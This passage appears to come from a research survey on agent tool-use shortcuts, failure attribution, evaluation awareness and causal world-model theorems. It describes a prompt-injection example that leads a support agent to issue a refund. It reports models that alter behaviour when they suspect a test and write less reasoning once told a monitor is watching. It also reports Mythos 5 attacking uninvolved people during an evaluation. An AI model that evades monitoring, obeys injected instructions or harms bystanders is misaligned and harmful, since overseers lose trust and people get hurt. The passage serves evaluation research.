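For the reliance to count as spurious, Yang and colleagues also require that the tool gives no advantage on the question. They therefore looked at searching on maths questions, using both DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that the agents had not trained on. The search rates were as follows:

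| Cue attached to factual questions in training | DeepMath: without cue → with cue | Difference | GSM8K: without cue → with cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 2.7% → 22.6% | +19.9 | 0.9% → 40.1% | +39.2 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | +7.7 | 1.2% → 21.3% | +20.1 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | +21.7 | 0.0% → 9.5% | +9.5 |

A tag that mentions a web index might prompt searches just because of its wording. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave the same test to the untrained model and to agents trained on the same questions without a cue. Adding a cue raised their search rates by at most 1.8 percentage points, so nearly all of the effect came from training with the cue.

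With the web-index tag, the shortcut was hard to detect from the final answers. On GSM8K, the agent answered 83.0% of questions correctly with the tag and 84.4% without it, because an agent can make a useless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. With the answer-tag instruction, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. This 11.8-point drop is larger than the 9.5-point rise in searching, so the instruction probably harmed the answers in some other way too.

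### Does competence create the shortcut?

The code cues had much less effect. When they were attached to maths questions in training and then to factual questions in the test, they raised the rate of Python calls by at most 5.2 points. The first line of a Python script produced that largest increase, but little of it came from the training, since the same line raised the rate by 4.1 points in an agent trained without cues.

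Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. During the 30 training steps, accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well.

But the code cues might simply have been poor cues, so Yang and colleagues also swapped them, attaching code cues to factual questions and search cues to maths questions. The table gives the range of ΔTool over three cues and two test sets in each case. It refers to searching on maths questions in the first column and to Python calls on factual questions in the second:

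| | Cue attached to factual questions | Cue attached to maths questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search cues | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Code cues | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

Only one of the four combinations produced a clear shortcut. Learning to search well was not enough to produce one, because code cues attached to the factual questions had almost no effect. The cue apparently also had to suggest the tool. The answer-tag instruction fits this explanation less well, since it doesn't mention searching but had a larger effect on DeepMath than the "REFERENCE" tag.

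The evidence that competence matters is weak. It comes from one small model, with one training run per cue, and from a comparison between two tasks that differ in much more than how well the agent learned them. Before training, the model already answered about 58% of the DeepMath questions and 90% of the GSM8K questions correctly. If Python seldom corrected a wrong answer, GRPO would have reinforced Python calls only weakly, with or without a cue. How strongly training rewards the tool call might therefore matter more than competence, and an agent that was competent from the start might form no shortcut. Flat accuracy is also indirect evidence about tool use, since an agent could call Python on every question without getting more of them right.

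A better test would keep the task the same and vary the agent's competence, for example by continuing the maths training until accuracy rose and then testing the code cues again. Yang and colleagues suggest more broadly that agents become more susceptible to such shortcuts as they improve, but testing that would require this kind of measurement.

They did vary the strength of the correlation, using the answer-tag instruction. The percentage below is the share of training questions with the cue that were paired with searching, so at 50% the cue carried no information about which tool to use:

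| Correlation in training | ΔTool on DeepMath | ΔTool on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect largely vanished somewhere between 80% and 70%. More than half of it remained with exceptions in 20% of cases, whereas in CoinRun exceptions in only 2% of levels had made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tested one cue with one run at each level, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and they leave open whether it holds for other cues or larger training runs.

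### Penalizing unnecessary calls

A reward that depends only on the final answer does not discourage a useless search, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty:

total reward = task reward − 0.5 × number of unnecessary tool calls

A correct answer earns 0.5 if the agent made one unnecessary call and 0 if it made two. A wrong answer with no calls also earns 0. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, decides which calls are unnecessary. It uses the question, the tool's name and what the agent sent to the tool to judge whether a competent model could have answered correctly without it.

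With the penalty, search rates on maths questions fell to between 0.0% and 0.3%, whether or not the cue was present. Accuracy held up except on DeepMath with the web-index tag, where it was 55.2%, compared with 59.0% for the agent trained without a cue.

These results don't show that the agent stopped associating the cue with searching. An agent that never searches on maths questions will show a difference of zero even if the cue still makes searching slightly more attractive. Factual questions that the agent can sometimes answer from memory would be a more sensitive test. They would also show whether the penalty discourages useful searches. The reported results for penalized agents can't show this because they cover only maths.

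The repair also depends on how the judge decides whether a search is necessary. A 7-billion-parameter model may need to search for an answer that a large model can give from memory, so a judge that overestimates what the agent can answer from memory would penalize it for searches it needs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have its own biases.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

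Measuring ΔTool shows whether a feature changes what an agent's policy does on average over many questions. But developers often have the record of a single failed run and want to know which step caused the failure.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The third step is the harmful action, but the agent made the decision in the second. Asking another language model to read the record and identify the step that caused the harm works badly. The best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, was about 14%.

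Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats an agent's run as a structural causal model and intervenes on it. It can replace an action, a tool's result or part of the earlier record, or substitute a different language model from some step onwards. The basic intervention keeps all steps before step k unchanged, samples the action at step k again from the same model, and lets the agent continue. The tool repeats this many times. If the original failure becomes less frequent, the outcome was not yet fixed at step k.

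A complication is that redrawing one step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the agent looks up the order in step 1, decides in step 2 to refund with probability 0.6, and carries out the decision in step 3. The recorded run ended in a refund. The reruns would then give these results:

| Step redrawn | Probability of a refund | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 0.6 | −0.4 |
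| 2. Decide | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3. Carry out the decision | 1.0 | 0 |

Step 1 appears to matter as much as step 2 only because rerunning from step 1 gives the agent another chance at step 2. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which the confidence interval for the change excludes zero, here step 2, and calls it the point of commitment.

This rule makes the answer depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent reconsiders in step 3 and cancels the refund 5% of the time. In 20 reruns, that would happen about once, and the interval would include zero. In 1,000 reruns, it would happen about 50 times, the interval would exclude zero, and the point of commitment would move to step 3, even though the agent had not changed.

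Redrawing a step also measures only how much the outcome depended on chance. If the agent always obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message, redrawing its decision never prevents the refund, so the test doesn't identify any step as important. The analyst then has to edit the message, which is the same kind of intervention as adding or removing a cue.

### Sharing the blame between steps

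Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. For example, an agent might delete the wrong file only if it misreads the name in one step and skips the confirmation in another. For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Shah fixes the steps to their recorded actions one at a time, in a random order, and lets the remaining steps vary. Each step's contribution is the resulting rise in the probability of failure, averaged over many orders.

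Shah tested this on an artificial model with a known answer. The run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and the stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. If both steps are redrawn, the run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Fixing one step at its recorded mistake raises the probability to 0.3, and fixing both raises it to 1.

| Order | Contribution of step 1 | Contribution of step 2 |
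|---|---|---|
| Step 1 fixed first | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Step 2 fixed first | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The tool estimated effects of 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect. Redrawing one step at a time would have given 0.91 for step 1 and 0.70 for step 2, which add up to more than the total effect.

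So far, the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from two artificial models of this kind. Real agents have longer runs, and the number of combinations of steps grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the tool has to sample them within a fixed budget. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools, because real actions such as refunds can't be rerun 1,000 times.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) identifies which steps of a failed run were responsible by trying to repair them. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. Across four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

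Calling a step "responsible" because correcting it repairs the run overstates the evidence that the step caused the failure. The model that proposes the corrections knows that the run failed, and it could repair almost any failed maths solution by replacing the last step with the right answer, wherever the mistake occurred. Causal Agent Replay avoids this problem by sampling the new action from the agent itself.

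Bonagiri and colleagues executed the altered runs on only one of the four benchmarks, a set of programming problems. On the other three, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted the outcome. On the programming problems, the method repaired 41.2% of failures, compared with 80.3% for Self-Refine, which lets the model criticize and rewrite its whole answer without looking for a cause, though Self-Refine made larger edits.

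The method also needs the agent to write its reasoning as separate labelled steps, which lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1% with ordinary reasoning to 75.0%. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%. Many of the failures the method explained may therefore have been caused by the labelled-step format.

### Why the counterfactual has to be executed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that predictions and readings of transcripts cannot support a claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. The analyst should save the agent and its environment partway through a run, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the agent continue. They describe four kinds of change:

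- Repair earlier errors in the record.
- Attribute the same text to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent itself.
- Replace the record with harmless material of the same length.
- Insert an error where there was none.

Earlier experiments of these kinds found large effects. In one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of the model's own reasoning. In another, models playing a repeated cooperation game had a record of 80 earlier rounds. Replacing nearly all of that record with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

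Files can be part of the history too. When coding agents had to fix a series of bugs, they fixed 58.9% of them if the experimenters reset the code to a correct state each time, and 36.5% if the agents inherited the results of their own earlier work. Resetting the code changes the environment itself, whereas editing the record changes only what the agent reads about it. If an agent has deleted a file and the analyst removes the deletion from the record, the agent continues with a history that doesn't match its files, which might never happen in practice.

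Counting where malicious instructions appear in unsafe runs is weak evidence of what an agent responds to. In a collection of 24,000 runs, some contained hidden malicious instructions. When the agent carried out an unsafe action in these runs, the instructions had come from an online service's response 84.9% of the time, and otherwise from local files, memory or tool descriptions. But the benchmark's designers had put the instructions in service responses in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high count doesn't show that agents trust online services too much. Attacks succeeded in 57.9% of runs with the instructions in service responses and 56.5% of the others. After adjustment for the type of attack and the type of risky behaviour, the odds ratio for service responses compared with other sources was 1.15, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with a sizeable effect in either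 direction.

The second concerns executed reruns, which can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 partly completed tasks in an environment where tools fail at random. They restored each task five times and completed each copy using a fixed program with no language model. The five copies matched in all 24 cases. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

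The saved files were byte-for-byte identical, but they omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. All five copies started that sequence at the same wrong place, so they matched one another but not the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, every copy matched the original.

This supports their demand that researchers compare a restored run with the original before changing anything, and report how often the two agree. They say no existing method reports this figure, including Causal Agent Replay, which they consider the closest to their standard. But the experiment does not show that published attributions are wrong. The task's final grade never differed between the copies and the original, and nobody has measured how much errors of this kind alter a language-model agent's behaviour.

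How exact a copy has to be depends on the claim. To say that a particular run would have succeeded without a certain message, the analyst needs the same random events to occur again. To say that the message makes failure more likely, the analyst needs only many independent restored runs that follow the same distribution as the original. Five copies that share one random sequence count as only one sample, because the same tool failures occur in all of them.

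### Randomness between reruns

In a gridworld, an analyst can reuse the random seed. With a language model on a company's servers, reusing the seed often fails to reproduce the output, because the calculations can vary with the number of requests the server handles together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of calls they compared matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Shah notes that even with a controlled model, it is hard to match random events between two runs once their texts diverge.

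*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks counterfactual reruns above other evidence about what each step contributed, but notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing online services limit reruns too. For example, a search engine may return different pages during the rerun.

The analyst needs repeated runs both with and without the edit. Suppose an agent fails a task 60% of the time. If someone deletes a suspicious but irrelevant sentence from a failed run and reruns the agent, it will succeed 40% of the time anyway. CausalFlow's rule, which accepts an edit if at least one of three attempts succeeds, would pass an irrelevant edit with probability 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78 if the later steps vary at random.

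Rerunning the unedited version provides the right comparison, but results from a small number of runs are still misleading. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 20 unedited runs and 13 of 20 edited ones, its success rate differs by 25 percentage points, but a difference at least that large would occur in roughly one in ten experiments even if the edit had no effect.

### Agents that recognize a test

More runs do not help if the edit also changes whether the agent treats the situation as real. Agent A in the grass-and-sand maze could not represent the possibility that someone was testing it. Current language models often write about this possibility in their reasoning.

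*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, covers tests that the institute ran on models before their release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The same article describes an OpenAI finding that agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching, so telling agents that they are being watched can itself change their behaviour.

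An edit may therefore act along two paths:

- edit → feature of interest → action
- edit → signs of a test → action

Suppose an agent deletes protected files in 30% of runs if it treats the situation as real and in 10% if it treats it as a test. An analyst adds a note from a manager to see whether authority affects the agent. The note has no effect of its own, but it looks contrived, and the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test rises from 20% to 80%. Deletions then fall from

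0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

to

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14.

The analyst would see a drop of 12 percentage points and might conclude that the agent defers to managers. If suspicion had been equally common with and without the note, there would have been no drop.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings. The study compared the models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, although they might be expected to behave better there.

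This may be because the models sometimes mistook genuine warnings for malicious instructions planted in the text, which they had reason to ignore. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they guessed it was about resisting planted instructions.

These two percentages show only an association. A strangely worded warning could both suggest the wrong purpose and be easier to ignore, so the guess may not have caused the failure. Telling the models the purpose in randomly chosen runs would test whether it did. The test situations also matched real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it underestimated how often they respect warnings.

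In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) stresses the difference between recognizing a test and acting differently because of it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that the company says little about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

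Discarding the runs in which an agent mentions a test does not solve the problem. The agent may recognize a test without saying so in writing, and Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that this may happen more often than its measurements detect. The discarded runs also differ from the rest in other ways. If the manager's note makes the agent suspicious mainly when it is reasoning carefully, the edited runs that remain will mostly be careless ones.

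A better approach is to add an equally odd note that lacks the feature being tested, such as one from a colleague with no authority, and compare the two edited versions. Yang and colleagues had a similar safeguard, since their comparison agents saw the same strange tags and did not start searching. Starting from records of real use also helps, though OpenAI found that a model may still notice that it is in a simulation if the tools' invented replies are inconsistent.

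An agent can also be wrong when it says a situation is simulated, or this may not be the real reason for its action. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the test is a simulation.

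## What robust behaviour implies about an agent's causal knowledge

An intervention test shows how an agent behaves after one change, but theorists have also asked what an agent must know to behave well after every change. An early answer was the good regulator theorem of 1970. The theorem proves much less than its common reading, that anything able to control a system must have a model of it, because the "model" can be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

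Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof also provides a method for recovering the causal graph from the agent's choices.

### The task, the shifts and the regret bound

The theorem concerns a single decision, with three kinds of variable:

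- Chance variables describe the environment and affect one another according to an unknown causal graph. They include all common causes.
- The decision is the agent's choice, made after observing some of the chance variables, or none.
- The utility is a number that depends on the decision and on some of the chance variables. The agent should make its expected value as high as possible.

A local intervention applies a fixed rule to the value of a variable, such as setting it to a constant, moving an object three squares to the left, or turning every yes into a no. The rule cannot refer to other variables, so an analyst can define it without knowing the graph. A mixture carries out one of several local interventions with chosen probabilities. The agent is told which intervention or mixture applies but gets no practice under it. The theorem requires the agent's regret to be at most δ, meaning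 that its expected utility under every mixture must be within δ of the best possible.

A further assumption is that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the utility, which is true of forecasting the weather but not of driving a car. The best policy must also depend on how the environment behaves, because otherwise the agent could ignore it.

Under these assumptions, the choices of a zero-regret agent are enough to identify the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. This includes relations between variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned environments in which some effect on expected utility cancels exactly. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the causal model can calculate good policies for all these interventions.

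### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a courier's program chooses each morning between a bridge and a tunnel, before it can observe the wind or the state of the bridge. An open bridge is worth 1, a closed bridge 0, and the tunnel always 0.6. Wind blows on 30% of days. The bridge is closed on 70% of windy days and 10% of calm ones. The analyst knows the payoffs but none of these percentages, and recovers them as follows:

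1. Pick an intervention to measure, such as making the day windy. Told of this, the program takes the tunnel.
2. Pick a second intervention for which the payoffs alone make the other route better, such as holding the bridge open.
3. Tell the program that the first intervention will happen with probability q and the second otherwise. Raise q from 0 until the program switches from the bridge to the tunnel.
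4. Calculate the probability that makes the two routes equally good at that point.

If wind closes the bridge with probability p, the bridge is worth q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp on average. This equals the tunnel's 0.6 when qp = 0.4. The program switches at q = 0.571, so p = 0.4/0.571 = 0.70.

When the program prefers the bridge under the intervention being measured, the analyst mixes it with closing the bridge instead, and the equation becomes q(1 − p) = 0.6. Three measurements are enough:

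| Intervention measured | Mixed with | Switching point q | Implied probability of a closed bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the day windy | Hold the bridge open | 0.571 | 0.70 |
| Make the day calm | Close the bridge | 0.667 | 0.10 |
| Leave the wind alone | Close the bridge | 0.833 | 0.28 |

Setting the wind changes how often the bridge is closed, so the graph has an arrow from wind to bridge. If w is the share of windy days, then 0.7w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.28, so w = 0.3. The analyst now has the whole model without having observed the wind or the bridge.

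In larger graphs, the analyst starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back to their causes. At each step, the analyst intervenes to fix the variables that are not on the path, so there is only one unknown probability to calculate from each switching point.

### Agents that make small mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If the courier's program can lose up to 0.05, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.50 and q = 0.64 in the first measurement, so the analyst's estimate of p could be anything from 0.62 to 0.80. In the second measurement, the estimate could be anything from 0.02 to 0.17. These ranges don't overlap, so the analyst can still tell that there is an arrow from wind to bridge. If wind raised the probability of closure only from 0.10 to 0.12, errors this large would prevent the analyst from detecting the arrow.

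Richens and Everitt prove that, for small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Their method adds an arrow only when the possible ranges do not overlap, so it can miss weak arrows but never adds a false one.

A simulation also tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two actions and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the method still identified the direction of causation correctly in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. These are the smallest graphs with a causal direction to find, and the simulation does not show how many queries a realistic graph would need.

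### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent observes the full state, acts over many steps and receives goals made up of ordered subgoals, such as reaching a machine and then repairing it. A goal's depth is its number of subgoals. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

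The proof again uses a choice between two alternatives. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with an unknown probability. The analyst asks the robot to push ten times, with the door closed again after each success. The robot must use its first action to bet on either at most k openings or more than k. If an optimal robot bets on "more than 6" when k is 6 but on "at most 7" when k is 7, the probability must be between about 0.65 and 0.74.

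In general, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its environment. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error even though their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem.

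The theorem does not apply to a myopic agent, which pursues only goals that its next action can achieve. If such an agent pushes a door instead of pulling it, we learn that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling. But that could be true whether pushing works always, never or half the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's choices put no limits on any single transition probability. Bets on repeated attempts do limit it, because they compare that probability with a known number instead of another unknown probability.

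### Why predicting transitions is not enough

The 2025 theorem recovers the probability of each next state after each action. This is causal knowledge of what the agent's actions do, but it does not determine how variables within the same state affect each other. Suppose wind and bridge are two parts of the next state, with these probabilities:

| | Bridge closed | Bridge open |
|---|---|---|
| Windy | 0.21 | 0.09 |
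| Calm | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The figures fit a model in which wind closes the bridge, with the percentages given earlier. They fit equally well with a model in which the bridge is closed on 28% of days for other reasons and its closure makes wind more likely. In that model, there is wind on 75% of days when the bridge is closed and 12.5% of days when it is open. An agent that plans in the unaltered environment does equally well with either model.

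The models make different predictions once someone sets the wind. If someone makes the day windy, the correct model gives a 70% chance of closure, so the program takes the tunnel and earns 0.6. The reversed model still gives 28%, so the program takes the bridge and earns 0.3 on average. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent therefore needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals.

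Richens and Everitt therefore argue that if the training data are consistent with both causal directions, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts without further assumptions. An agent could still have the right causal model by luck or because of its inductive biases.

### Weaker assumptions

Requiring that the decision leave the environment unchanged excludes most of reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the causal result holds without this requirement. An earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car that alters the traffic it drives in. Their algorithm for recovering the causal model uses an agent that chooses optimally under each shift.

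The 2025 theorem assumed an agent that never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided that δ is below 1/2, and requires only that the agent handle goals with two alternatives. The limit on δ makes sense because an agent that chooses between the alternatives by tossing a coin, and then pursues its choice as well as possible, always achieves at least half the best probability of success, although its choice carries no information about which alternative is easier. The paper also extends the theorem to partly observed environments, but under another way of framing partial observability, even an optimal agent need not know the transition probabilities.

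Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret over a set of test bets. If the two sides of a bet succeed with probabilities u and 1 − u, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible result is

δ = w × |2u − 1| / max(u, 1 − u)

An agent with a regret of 0.03 picks the worse side 4% of the time when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but 39% of the time when they are 0.52 and 0.48. Low average regret is therefore weak evidence of what an agent knows unless many of the bets have a clear favourite.

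In partly observed environments, different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so Nayebi asks only what the agent can predict about future observations. Even-odds bets are not enough to recover the agent's probabilities, because an optimal agent bets on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Giving the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance, reveals the probability.

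Nayebi also proves a result about memory, similar to that of Yamin and colleagues but for average regret. If one bet is clearly favoured after one history and the opposite bet is clearly favoured after another, an agent with low average regret cannot treat the two histories alike.

None of this recovers counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case after a different action. Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities do not determine them. For example, the two versions of the machine operator's noise agreed on every experiment but implied different counterfactuals.

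### Objections to the causal theorem

The most detailed criticism comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, which objects that the theorem's agent is told about each intervention directly, while real agents have to notice changes through their ordinary observations. One of the theorem's authors replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so an agent that can do it must also have learned a causal model.

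The reply is logically correct, but it makes the theorem apply to fewer agents. The courier's program receives no observations before it chooses, so without information about the wind it could not adapt, however good its model. Many real agents would fail to meet the regret bound for the same reason.

Another objection in the post is that the set of interventions is too broad. Mixtures of interventions can give a variable any distribution, and the agent must do well under all of them, including changes to variables it cannot observe. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this and expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still reveal part of the model, but they have not shown which part.

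The proof sometimes hides an input from the agent, which Richens and Everitt count as a local intervention. A smaller objection in the post is that this isn't a local intervention, because setting a variable to a constant would hide its natural value but also change everything the variable affects. Coping with missing inputs is therefore an additional requirement on the agent.

The post's most important objection is that "world model" suggests something inside the agent, while the theorem is only about behaviour. An analyst would recover almost the same graph from a table that listed the right route for every mixture, in steps of one percentage point, as from a program that reasoned about wind. The graph also depends on the variables the analyst chooses. Questioning a doctor about salt intake and blood pressure would produce a different graph from questioning the same doctor about diet and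 cardiovascular risk.

Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit for their theorem, which proves that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent plans with it. To find where a model lies in a network and whether the network uses it, researchers must intervene on the network's internal activity. Richens and Everitt cite an example in which researchers altered a network's internal representation of an Othello board, and its predictions of legal moves changed to match.

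### What follows for testing

The theorems assume an agent that does well under a very large set of interventions or goals. Passing a few tests is much weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst runs three tests, making the day windy in one, making it calm in another, and leaving the weather alone in the third. A program with the rule "tunnel if told it will be windy, otherwise bridge" passes all three with zero regret. So does a program that acts as if wind closes the bridge 45% of the time. The tests show only that the program acts as if the chance of the bridge being closed is above 40% on windy days and below 40% on calm ones.

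Intermediate interventions reveal more. If the analyst makes the day windy with probability 0.8 and otherwise holds the bridge open, the program that relies on the 45% figure takes the bridge, because it calculates the bridge's value as 1 − 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.64. The true value is 0.44, which is 0.16 less than the tunnel's. Tests close to the point where the best action changes are therefore the most informative about an agent's causal knowledge.

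A failed test does not show that an agent lacks causal knowledge, since an agent with a good model can plan badly or have a different goal. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had high regret for the intended goal, but they had learned a good deal about how the game works.

A different goal also distorts the probabilities an analyst infers from an agent's choices, because the calculation assumes the utility is known. Suppose the courier's program has the correct probabilities but learned to value the tunnel at 0.5 instead of 0.6. It then switches at q = 0.714. An analyst who assumes 0.6 would conclude that the program assigns a probability of 0.4/0.714 = 0.56 to wind closing the bridge, and would mistake a difference in goals for an error in the program's probabilities.
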